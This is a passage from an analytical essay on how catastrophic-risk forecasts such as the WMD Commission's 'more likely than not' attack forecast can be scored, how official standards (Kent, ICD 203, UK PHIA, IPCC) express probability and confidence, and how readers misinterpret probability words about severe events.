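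Garwin's estimate was annual, and it has fared much worse than Allison's. If the risk were 20% a year, the chance of no nuclear explosion in an American or European city in the nineteen years from March 2007 to March 2026 would be 1.4% (0.8^19). At the 10% Garwin also allowed, it would be 13.5%. Lewis's guess was about a tenth of Garwin's main figure, or 2% a year, which makes the chance 68%. A reader who considered 20% and 2% equally likely in 2007 should now think there is only about a 2% chance that Garwin's figure was the right one.

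In Garwin's defence, he applied the figure to "the next year" when he repeated it, and Lewis extended it over decades, according to the exchange in Arms Control Wonk. If Garwin meant 2007 alone, and his estimate and the alternative started with equal weight, one year without an attack would only shift the weights to 45% and 55%.

### Escape clauses

Allison's 2004 forecast and the commission's were both conditional. In The Washington Times, Allison described his condition as governments staying "on autopilot, doing no more and no less than they are doing today". Read strictly, that condition is never met, because no government does exactly the same thing for ten years. A conditional forecast applies only when its condition is met, so otherwise nobody can score it.

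The bets Allison made with colleagues are a better record of what he believed. By his account, he owed the money if no attack came, regardless of what governments did. Staking $51 against $49 on those terms makes sense only if he thought the chance of an attack was at least 51%, after allowing for possible government action.

Even a forecaster who isn't looking for an excuse faces a problem here, because a warning that worked looks much like a warning that was wrong. Take three views of the decade after 2004, and give each a third of the weight:

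- The risk was 51%, and the world was lucky.
- The risk would have been 51%, but preventive action cut it to 10%.
- The risk was 5% all along.

After one decade without an attack, the probability that luck explains it falls to 21%, compared with 38% for successful action and 41% for a low risk. The decade is evidence against luck, but it barely helps distinguish successful action from a low risk, because a decade without an attack was almost equally likely under both (90% and 95%).

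To tell them apart, forecasters would have to state in advance which actions count as decisive, the deadline for taking them, and who will judge whether they were taken. They would also have to give one probability of an attack if those actions are taken and another if they aren't. It would help to record other predictions too, such as how many serious attempts terrorists will make to get bomb material, because checking these would provide evidence even if no attack ever came.

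Bunn's worked example allows this kind of check because it assumes 0.6 attempts a year, or about twelve in twenty years. Global Security Review suggests that perhaps no group has ever "legitimately tried" to develop a nuclear device. If that is true of the years since Bunn wrote, his figure for attempts was far too high, and governments can take less credit for the absence of an attack. It is probably not true of all history. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes how Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to mine uranium and hire Russian nuclear scientists in the 1990s, and also covers al-Qaeda's alleged attempts to buy weapons and material. However, those efforts mostly came before Allison's forecast, and later ones may have stayed secret.

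Later assessments by the commission and its leaders suggest that the world did not act "decisively and with great urgency" after the commission's warning. In January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism gave the US government Fs for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack, for congressional oversight, and for recruiting national security experts. It added that the risk had "continued to grow". In October 2011 the commission's leaders, Graham and Talent, issued more grades through a new organisation, the WMD Center. Its *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011) gave mostly Ds and Fs for readiness to handle large-scale biological events.

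By their own account, the condition still held more than halfway to the deadline, so they should accept having their forecast scored. They could reply that they graded only the United States, that the 2011 grades covered response rather than prevention, and that the 2010 report praised President Obama's work on nuclear security. But it would be odd for them to credit the government with averting the attack after giving it failing grades twice.

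The 2010 report card contained another possible excuse, that "fortuitous circumstances" might reduce the risk, for example if hostile groups became less dangerous or an attack fizzled. But a 51% forecast already leaves 49% for every way the attack might not happen, including luck, so using luck to excuse the forecast afterwards counts it twice.

### Did action change the odds?

Allison's 2018 article compares nine actions that lowered the risk with nine developments that raised it. The actions include the campaign against al-Qaeda's leaders, the closure or conversion of more than 50 research reactors that ran on weapons-usable uranium, and the four Nuclear Security Summits held between 2010 and 2016. The number of countries with material for a terrorist's bomb fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016. The developments include North Korea's growing stockpile, Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons,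 and the end of most American help in securing Russian material after 2014.

Allison gives none of the eighteen entries a weight, so the equal length of the lists is no evidence about the net effect. Bunn's model shows what weighing them would involve. If better security halved a group's chance of obtaining material, the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to about 16%. If the number of capable groups then doubled, the risk would return to 29%. Readers could dispute an estimate that the summits halved that chance, but Allison gives no such estimates.

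He concludes that the world has been "running faster" but also "falling further behind". He had told Congress much the same in January 2009, in testimony published by the Belfer Center. If the world had been falling behind all that time, the chance of an attack ought to have risen well above the 2004 figure, yet his net assessment in 2018 was still "slightly greater than even". An unchanged figure would mean that preventive work had only kept pace with the new dangers. Luck would then have to explain the decade without an attack, but the absence of an attack is itself evidence against that explanation.

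Allison's own article weakens the estimate more than any critic's arithmetic does. He finds that since 2001 more people had come to have a motive to attack the United States, and the means and opportunities to do so had also grown, yet nothing like the attacks of that year had followed. He writes that just after those attacks, someone willing to bet that the country would go sixteen years without a terrorist attack killing more than 100 people could have got odds of 1,000 to 1. He explains the absence of such attacks by calling organisation the terrorists' "Achilles' heel", whereas the commission had listed their organisational sophistication among its four reasons for alarm. Allison doubts whether analysts, himself included, understand terrorism well. If analysts overestimated terrorists in general, they probably overestimated nuclear terrorists too.

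Some of the protections on his list have since weakened. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) finds that many of the summits' 935 commitments and achievements can't be undone, but stocks of nuclear material are still growing and global attention has waned. The 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme was one of Allison's nine favourable factors. By April 2026 he was on a Harvard panel discussing a war over that programme (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The lack of an attack while these protections weakened is mild evidence that the underlying risk was lower than he thought.

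Allison falls back on the argument that the difference between 51% and 15% doesn't matter much, because the damage would be enormous and prevention costs little. That is a good argument for prevention. In 2008 he cited a RAND estimate that a nuclear explosion at the port of Long Beach would cost more than $3 trillion, and a 5% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of at least $150 billion. But if 15% or even 5% would justify the same policies, he didn't need to claim 51%.

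### Scoring the 2013 forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its common form, you write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract that from the forecast probability, and square the difference. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Squaring rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*, the score they should expect is

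p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 20% but announces 51% to get attention should expect a score that is worse by 0.31², or about 0.10.

Judging the commission's forecast, though, requires deciding whether the predicted attack took place. In April 2013, eight months before the deadline, a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama and Senator Wicker, who had warned in his newsletter of a biological attack by 2013. Ricin is a biological toxin, so the letters fit the broad definition that Graham and Talent gave the Senate. But they fall short of even the single letter bomb that Sokolski described to the Arms Control Association, because they hurt nobody, and they cost far less than the anthrax letters of 2001. Prosecutors also said the sender was trying to frame a local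 rival, so it is doubtful that he was a terrorist. Talent seems to have had something much worse in mind. GW Today's *Former Senators Warn of Biological Weapon Attack* quotes him calling an attack "probable within a five-year period", with anthrax, ebola and plague as the examples.

The verdict therefore depends on the definition, and the score depends on which probability "more likely than not" stood for.

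| What counts | Happened by end of 2013? | Score at 51% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion or mass-casualty biological attack | No | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Any terrorist use of a chemical or biological agent, however small | Yes | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Any attack that US prosecutors charge as use of a weapon of mass destruction | Yes, in Boston | 0.24 | 0.01 |

If the commission meant 51%, its forecast would score about the same whether it was right or wrong, and about the same as a guess by someone who had no idea. If it meant 90%, the forecast would score very well if right and very badly if wrong. Since the commissioners gave neither a number nor a usable definition, nobody can score them fairly. Some warnings are even vaguer. No future event could contradict the title of UN Geneva's *nuclear terror threat has never been so high* (2026).

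A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster, especially when the forecast is close to 50%, but a series can be strong evidence. If ten unrelated forecasts of 51% all fail, the forecaster was either badly calibrated or very unlucky, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a one in 1,250 chance of that result. Allison's forecasts provide far fewer separate tests than their number suggests. The 2004 and April 2008 forecasts and the commission's forecast cover largely the same years, so one decade without an attack counts against all three. Only the forecasts of 1995, 2004 and 2018 cover separate periods. If "every reason to anticipate" in 1995 meant at least 51%, a well-calibrated forecaster would have at most a 12% chance of missing all three, so the misses are suspicious but far from conclusive.

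Forecasts also have to cover the same length of time to be compared. Garwin's 20% scores only 0.04 for each empty year, which looks far better than Allison's 0.26 for an empty decade. But 20% a year is 89% over ten years, which scores 0.80 if the decade is empty. When the event never happens, the lowest forecast always scores best, though 1% and one in a million score almost the same. A commission could have let readers check its judgment by adding a dozen forecasts of more frequent events, such as thefts of weapons-usable material or arrests of people trying to make pathogens into weapons, with a deadline every year.

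## What do official standards ask a report to show?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that agreed on the wording, thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman of the State Department's planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds and was startled to hear Kent's figure. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

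*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) used the episode to argue that analysts need a few expressions with fixed meanings. Governments and scientific bodies have since written rules of this kind, and several also cover how much reasoning a report must show. None of the rules below were binding on the WMD Commission, but they help show what its sentence left out.

### Kent's five grades

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, started with eleven expressions and gave them up, because their evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions. They settled on five grades:

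- Almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- Probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- Chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- Probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

"More likely than not" is not on Kent's list, and it covers three of his grades. A commissioner could have used one of Kent's approved synonyms, "chances a little better" than even, to mean 55%, or "probable" to mean 75%. The sentence does meet another of Kent's demands, that a judgment be "unmistakably ours", because it opens with "The Commission believes".

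Kent also had a rule for important events for which nobody can honestly give odds. The analyst should call them "possible", without adding "serious" or "distinct". Under that rule, a commission with no basis for odds would have written that terrorists may use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013. That statement is true but would probably have received little press coverage. Kent wrote that analysts resist the rule because officials who are told that an estimate is impossible ask what the analysts are paid for. Allison later faced similar pressure from his referees.

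On Kent's scale, a 30% chance is "probably not", even though a 30% chance of a catastrophe is alarming. Kent noticed this problem, but the only solution he suggested was to use more words.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought his scheme gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully graded meaning, which Kent admitted and deplored. The CIA's introduction to his essay says that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency went further than Kent and tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to the CIA's *ICs Struggle to Express*.

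### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203 now requires US intelligence analysts who express a likelihood to choose from seven bands, which run from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the directive as *Analytic Standards* (2015), and it was most recently reapproved in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

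Britain has a similar scale, which Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) published the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look too precise. The table shows each scale's term for five probabilities, all of which fit the commission's phrase. The last column shows the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses.

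| What the commissioners meant | Kent | US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Chances about even | Roughly even chance | No term | More likely than not |
| 60% | Chances about even | Likely | Likely | More likely than not |
| 70% | Probable | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 90% | Almost certain | Very likely | Highly likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain | Extremely likely |

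The British scale has gaps between its bands, apparently on purpose. One gap runs from 50% to about 55%, so the scale has no term for 51%, Allison's favourite figure. An analyst who put the probability at 51% would have to decide whether the evidence supported "likely" or only "realistic possibility", the band from 40% to just under 50%.

Both countries also require analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that the event will happen, and confidence is how well supported that estimate is. You can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. You might also give a team a 50% chance of winning a match when you have never heard of either side, but your confidence would be low, because one newspaper article could move you to 80%. ODNI forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers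 confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

In Britain, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They then have to explain in a short statement where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Secrecy is a poor reason to leave this out, because an intelligence agency, or an AI company that withholds evidence from a risk report, can usually describe what kind of information is missing without revealing the information itself.

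The commission's sentence gives no confidence level, which matters because the commissioners' confidence may have been low. Sokolski complained that they had seen little information on some subjects. If readers had known that the commissioners were giving 51% with low confidence, they would have treated the forecast as a rough guess that the next good piece of evidence could change.

### What the American directive would have added

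Most of the US directive is about the reasons analysts give for their judgments. Analysts must "indicate and explain the basis for the uncertainties" in their major judgments, which means naming the gaps in their knowledge and explaining how much their conclusions depend on assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also identify indicators, which are developments that would change the estimate if observed, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones.

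An analyst following the directive would have had to state the key assumption behind the forecast of a mass-casualty attack, that a group would recruit skilled people, and list signs that this was happening, such as a microbiologist leaving a weapons institute for a known group. Readers could then have revised the forecast each year instead of waiting until 2013 to see whether it was right.

ODNI also wants analysts to be clear about the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome. The commission's sentence is good on timing, weak on likelihood and worst on the nature of the event. In the invented example given earlier, a five-year chance of 51% for any attack included only 2.5% for a catastrophe. In the directive's terms, that forecast would read roughly like this:

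> There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that terrorists will use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Any such attack will probably be small. There is almost no chance (1–5%) of one that causes mass casualties.

On this scale, a 2.5% chance that terrorists destroy a city or start an epidemic counts as "almost no chance", which is a terrible description of an enormous risk. The directive has no term for anything below 1%. In the British version, "remote chance" covers both one in 25 and one in a million, although the second is 40,000 times smaller. Verbal scales are therefore least informative at the low probabilities where most estimates of catastrophe lie. Printing the numbers in brackets, as above, helps readers understand the terms as the analyst intended. In an experiment reported in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), it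 raised readers' agreement with the US scale from 32% to 66%.

The commission would have had more trouble with the directive's rule that assessments "must not be distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy" of a policy. Talent's account of the 2013 date suggests that the commissioners chose it partly to convey urgency. An intelligence analyst who did that would break the rule, even if the belief behind the date was sincere. Congress had asked the commissioners for policy recommendations, so they could not avoid advocacy altogether, but they could have put the estimate in a separate chapter written by people who had no say in the recommendations.

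A 2008 report can't fairly be held to every detail of a 2015 directive, but the directive's first version dates from 2007. That version, as quoted by the National Intelligence University, required analysts to indicate their level of confidence "and explain the basis for ascribing it". It didn't define the levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. Still, if Sokolski was right that the commission's forecast was based on a government estimate, that estimate should have come with a confidence level and an explanation of that level. The commissioners could have tried to get both cleared for publication.

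Under the directive, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments" just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and a forecast that later proves wrong can still meet every requirement. Under Britain's separate list of general standards, PHIA (2025), judgments should likewise be "auditable", meaning fully referenced to a solid evidence base. By that standard, the commission would have needed a reference for "more likely than not", even if it led only to a classified file or a vote among its members.

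### The IPCC's traceable account

Of the four scales, only the IPCC's includes the commission's phrase, "more likely than not". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) lists it as an extra term for any probability above 50%. The bands overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is "more likely than not", "likely" (66–100%) and "very likely" (90–100%). But under the guidance, authors should choose the wording that conveys the most information, so when they write "more likely than not", a reader can reasonably infer that they couldn't support "likely". *World at Risk* gives its readers no basis for the same inference.

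Under the guidance, authors must judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high) before they use these terms. If both are good enough, they state a level of confidence in the finding, and they give a likelihood only if that confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so and give no probability. They must never use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", which is what some of the 50% answers in Lugar's survey may have meant.

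The commission would have had trouble meeting the IPCC's requirements. Answers about nuclear attack in Lugar's survey ranged from 0 to 100%, and there were no past cases. Because that is limited evidence with low agreement, the IPCC could not have used "more likely than not" here, although its rules allow the phrase in other cases. For the use of any chemical agent, which had hundreds of past cases, it could have written something close to "virtually certain".

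Whatever terms they choose, authors must also provide a "traceable account" in the text of the chapter. Mastrandrea and colleagues define this as a description of how the authors evaluated the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees. It can include the assumptions behind a conditional finding and the method of combining different lines of evidence. The commission could have explained in a page how many of the 250 interviewees gave a probability, for what event, and how the commissioners weighed those answers against the government's estimate.

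Several smaller pieces of advice also apply:

- Members of a group should consider writing down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The commission's chairmen aimed for unanimity from the outset.
- Authors should evaluate a conditional finding separately from its condition. The commission would have needed one probability that the world fails to act and another for an attack if it does fail.
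- Because wording affects how people read a risk, authors should consider giving both sides, here a 51% chance of an attack and a 49% chance of none.

*Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), a study of how IPCC authors use the guidance in three special reports, notes that the panel had not updated it since 2010, despite critics' complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its three scales were unclear. A traceable account would still help a reader even if the authors had chosen the wrong term from one of those scales.

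### A long analysis with a misleading summary

The US government's Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, misled readers even though there was an analysis behind it. The Atomic Energy Commission began it in 1972 to inform Congress about the law on liability for nuclear accidents. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), announced the final version in October 1975.

The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to the valves, pumps and human errors that could cause it. Once every branch has a probability, an analyst can multiply the probabilities along each path to disaster and add the results. Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism uses a similar method on a smaller scale.

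Most people read the executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), and few read its event trees and fault trees. According to the study's table of contents, part of the summary answered questions such as "Can a nuclear power plant explode like an atom bomb?" In a press release, the agency put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. It also said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

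After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method and called the work conscientious and honest. But they found the main report "inscrutable", and outside experts struggled to check it. They couldn't tell whether its probability for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty, though they couldn't say by how much.

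One reason was common cause failure. Suppose that each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. But if one in ten of the first pump's failures comes from something that also disables the second, such as a fire, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts. A modest mistake about independence therefore makes the estimate a hundred times too low. Lewis and colleagues also found errors that made estimates too high, because the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident.

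The reviewers criticized the summary most harshly. They called it "a poor description of the contents of the report" and said it played down the consequences of accidents and did not convey enough of the uncertainty. Lewis told the NRC that it was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and should never have been attached to the report. The executive summary of *World at Risk*, which opened with a frightening sentence, had much the same fault, although critics found it too alarming rather than too reassuring. In both reports, the part that everyone read gave a stronger impression than the evidence could support.

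In NRC (1979), the agency withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. It also told staff to send out copies only with the review attached. Kent's office had once taken a similar precaution, printing a warning in red across some speculative tables in case they became separated from their assumptions.

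The NRC kept the parts of the analysis that had adequate data behind them and supported wider use of the method. This was sensible because an analysis can be right about which risks are biggest even if its total is wrong. WASH-1400 had concluded that small coolant leaks and human error contributed a lot to the danger, which a bare figure of "one in five billion" would not have shown. The reviewers complained that the NRC had neglected this finding. Ten weeks after the agency's statement, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, coolant escaped, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted.

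### One in 100, or one in 100,000

A second engineering case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, had less analysis and a worse outcome. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail with the loss of the vehicle and crew. He reported their answers in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose one.

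The higher figure was close to what past flights suggested. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. He found a NASA argument for the lower figure, which was that a vehicle carrying people must have a chance of success very close to 100%. He asked whether this meant that the shuttle was that reliable or that it ought to be.

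Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance of at least one loss in 25 flights, while the managers' implied a 0.025% chance, nearly 900 times smaller. The accident was therefore much stronger evidence against the managers' estimate than a decade without a nuclear attack is against Allison's. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all and lost two crews.

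An unsupported probability can reassure people as easily as it can alarm them. A reassuring number may be more dangerous, because someone who doubts a warning can ask for the evidence, while a manager who hears that the risk is "1 in 100,000" has no obvious reason to ask for more.

### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose that a report does everything these standards ask, and its analysis yields a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why readers still shouldn't adopt that probability as their own. The analysis gives the chance of the event if the argument is sound. Readers need the chance of the event, full stop, and must allow for mistakes in the theory, the model or the arithmetic:

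P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(event | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Take the figure of one in five billion a year from the NRC's press release. Imagine a reader who is 99% sure that the argument behind it is sound, and who thinks that if it is flawed the true risk is one in a million. These two inputs are invented. The calculation is then:

| | Risk in that case | Weight | Contribution |
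|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 1 in 5 billion | 99% | 0.0000000002 |
| Argument flawed | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.0000000100 |
| Total | | | 0.0000000102 |

The total is about one in 98 million, roughly fifty times the published risk, and 98% of it comes from the second row. If engineers made the plant ten times safer according to the same argument, the reader's total would fall by less than 2%. To lower it further, someone would have to make the argument more trustworthy, for example through the peer review that WASH-1400 lacked.

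The same reasoning applies to Mueller's one in a million for a terrorist nuclear plot. If there is a 5% chance that his multiplication misleads, and Bunn's 5.6% per attempt is right in that case, the reader's estimate becomes about 0.28%, nearly 3,000 times Mueller's. That is still reassuring, but it now depends almost entirely on how much the reader trusts Mueller's argument.

The formula matters mostly for very small probabilities, because large ones are much less sensitive to the chance that the argument is flawed. If there is a 20% chance that Bunn's ten-year estimate of 29% rests on a flawed argument, the reader's own estimate can be anywhere from 23% to 43%, depending on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. That range matters for policy, but it is far smaller than a factor of 3,000.

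The added inputs are guesses, but leaving out the second term means guessing that the argument cannot be wrong, which is harder to defend. Nobody can look up the chance that an argument about reactors or terrorists is flawed, and if it is flawed, the probability of the event is whatever the reader would have believed without it. Someone who wants a frightening answer can get one by choosing a high enough figure. Showing the analysis helps because readers who can see the steps have some basis for deciding how far to trust them.

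### Using such estimates for nuclear war

There are far fewer data on nuclear war than on reactor accidents. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which Congress ordered, describes how American analysts have historically assessed the risks despite this lack of data. For equipment, they used methods like those of WASH-1400. For example, designers had to show that if a weapon's explosive accidentally went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT was no more than one in a million. For human decisions, such as whether a crisis would escalate or whether war would become more likely if more countries had nuclear weapons, analysts mostly relied on expert judgment and war games.

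The numbers therefore cover the parts of the problem that engineers can test, and often omit the most important part. The National Academies committee found that few assessments examined in detail how a weapons accident during an intense crisis might lead to war. When NATO decided in 1979 to put new missiles in Europe, analysts studied what the missiles on each side could do, but the committee knew of no assessment of how the deployments would affect the risk of nuclear war. A one-in-a-million figure for an accidental explosion is useful to a weapons designer, but a president who took it for the risk of accidental war would make the same mistake as a reader of the WASH-1400 summary.

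Scouras, who served on the committee but wrote for himself, says a usable estimate needs a time frame and a statement of its uncertainty. He concedes that people are bad at giving ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time, but says that if nobody asks experts for a range, readers easily assume the uncertainty is negligible. He also warns against reporting only the product of probability and damage. A 1% chance of 100 million deaths and a certainty of one million deaths both come to one million expected deaths, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

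## Do such statements make readers overestimate the danger?

Readers can overestimate a danger by taking a forecast to mean a higher chance than its authors intended, or by understanding it correctly and believing a figure that is too high. Researchers can detect the first error by asking people what number they think a phrase stands for. The second is much harder to detect when the event is a catastrophe, because nobody knows the right number.

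Psychologists have tested fairly thoroughly how people interpret probability words about frightening events and how well they understand official scales, but have done much less work on forecasts given without reasons. The few studies of messages about AI extinction measure how concerned people become, which doesn't show whether they are too concerned.

### The same word for a worse event

The severity effect is the tendency to read the same probability phrase as a higher chance when the event is worse. It is hard to isolate because severe events also tend to be rare. A hurricane does more harm than a snow flurry but is also rarer, and people take that rarity into account when they interpret a forecast. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that an event's perceived severity and perceived base rate both influenced the numbers people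 attached to probability phrases.

An event's severity and its rarity can have opposite effects on how people interpret probability words. In 2003 Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag reported that people took these words to mean lower probabilities when the event was severe. This may not contradict the severity effect, because their more severe event was also the rarer one, and its rarity may have lowered the answers by more than its severity raised them.

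In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner isolated the effect of severity. Their participants read about an island, and the researchers varied how bad the outcome would be while keeping the event the same. In samples of 101, 83 and 191, participants interpreted the probability phrases as meaning higher chances when the outcome was severe.

*Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006) gives an idea of how much the severity of a medical condition can raise the probability people infer from the same word. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, or from deafness. The two conditions are about equally common in France. Participants then rated how well each figure from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor believed. The best-fitting figure averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

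That gap of 8 percentage points is small compared with the disagreement among participants, whose answers had a standard deviation of more than 30 points for each illness. Two people's estimates from the same sentence will therefore usually differ by far more than the severity of the event changes one person's estimate. If an 8-point shift also applied to the commission's sentence, readers would take a chance of 51% to be about 59%. That overestimate is much smaller than the twentyfold error readers could make by picturing a ruined city when the forecast also covered a single letter.

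### Tact or caution

Bonnefon and Villejoubert think the gap comes from politeness. A doctor who is almost sure that a patient will go deaf may still say "possibly" to soften the news, and patients know this. After participants had given their ratings, the researchers asked them why the doctor had used the word. For deafness, 60% thought the doctor was being tactful, compared with 17% for insomnia. Those who thought so put the chance above 70% for either illness. The 295 people who thought the doctor was really uncertain in both cases gave almost the same figure for each, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

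Most of the gap therefore arises because more people took the doctor's wording as tact when the news was about deafness. If 60% had also done so when it was about insomnia, the average for insomnia would have been about 65%. However, participants explained the wording after they had rated the numbers, so someone who had already chosen a high figure might have cited tact to justify it.

The other main explanation is that underestimating the probability of a severe event does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose you read that an attack is "more likely than not" and think every figure from 50% to 100% is equally plausible. If guessing too high and guessing too low are equally bad, your best guess is 75%, the middle of the range. If the harm grows in proportion to the error, and each point too low does four times as much harm as each point too high, your best guess is 4/(4 + 1) of the way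 up the range, or 90%. That figure is sensible for deciding how much to prepare, but it is a poor estimate of what the authors meant.

The two explanations have different implications for expert reports. A commission that wants to alert the public has little reason to soften its words, so if politeness is the cause, the effect should be weak. Readers who suspect the commission of exaggerating might even adjust its figure downwards. If the cause is the harm that underestimating a danger can do, readers should adjust the figure upwards whoever the author is. Harris and Corner's results seem to fit the second explanation better, since a forecast about an island doesn't give readers bad news about their own health.

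### Numbers, framing and repetition

Severity still affects how people interpret a probability when it is given in numbers instead of words. *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997) reports two studies in which people judged how large a chance was for hazards that could cause a catastrophe and for others that could not. The first study used 15 hazards of each kind and gave every hazard a chance of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Participants rated the same number as larger when the hazard could be catastrophic. The result held after the researchers controlled for the benefits people saw in each hazard and, in the second study, for possible confounds such as the base rate.

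This is weaker evidence of overestimation than it appears. Someone who calls a 1 in 1,000 chance "large" for a reactor accident and "small" for a broken ankle has read the number correctly both times. They may mean that the first risk is too large to accept, which is reasonable because the accident would do more harm. The study itself concluded that such ratings express more than probability, including people's attitudes to the hazardous activity.

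Probability words also direct attention towards one outcome. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a patient considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that its success was "quite uncertain". Of those who saw only numbers, 58% recommended it. People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%, so the difference between them came from which outcome the words brought to mind.

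"More likely than not" directs readers' attention to the attack. A commission that put the probability at 51% could also have written that it was far from certain that terrorists would strike by the end of 2013. Teigen's review suggests that readers would then have thought of reasons why an attack might not happen. They would probably have been less willing to support costly precautions, even though the probability was the same.

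Repetition may also raise readers' estimates. Teigen cites work by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people who heard two financial analysts each call a profit "rather likely" concluded that it was "quite likely". That inference is reasonable if the analysts have separate evidence. But a newspaper reader in 2009 could have seen nearly the same forecast from Allison, the commission and the Director of National Intelligence, whose opinions were probably not independent.

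### How well readers understand official scales

Readers often misunderstand what an organisation means by its probability words, even when the event is not a catastrophe. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports, such as one that called more frequent heat waves "very likely", and asked what numbers the authors had in mind. Wintle and colleagues did the same with eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Of their 924 participants, one group saw only the words, a second could click a link to the official table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets beside the phrase.

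The table shows how often readers' best guesses fell inside the official range.

| Format | IPCC terms | US intelligence terms |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 21% | 59% |
| Words, with a separate table available | 19% | 64% |
| Words, with a range that pops up | Not tested | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 30% | 82% |

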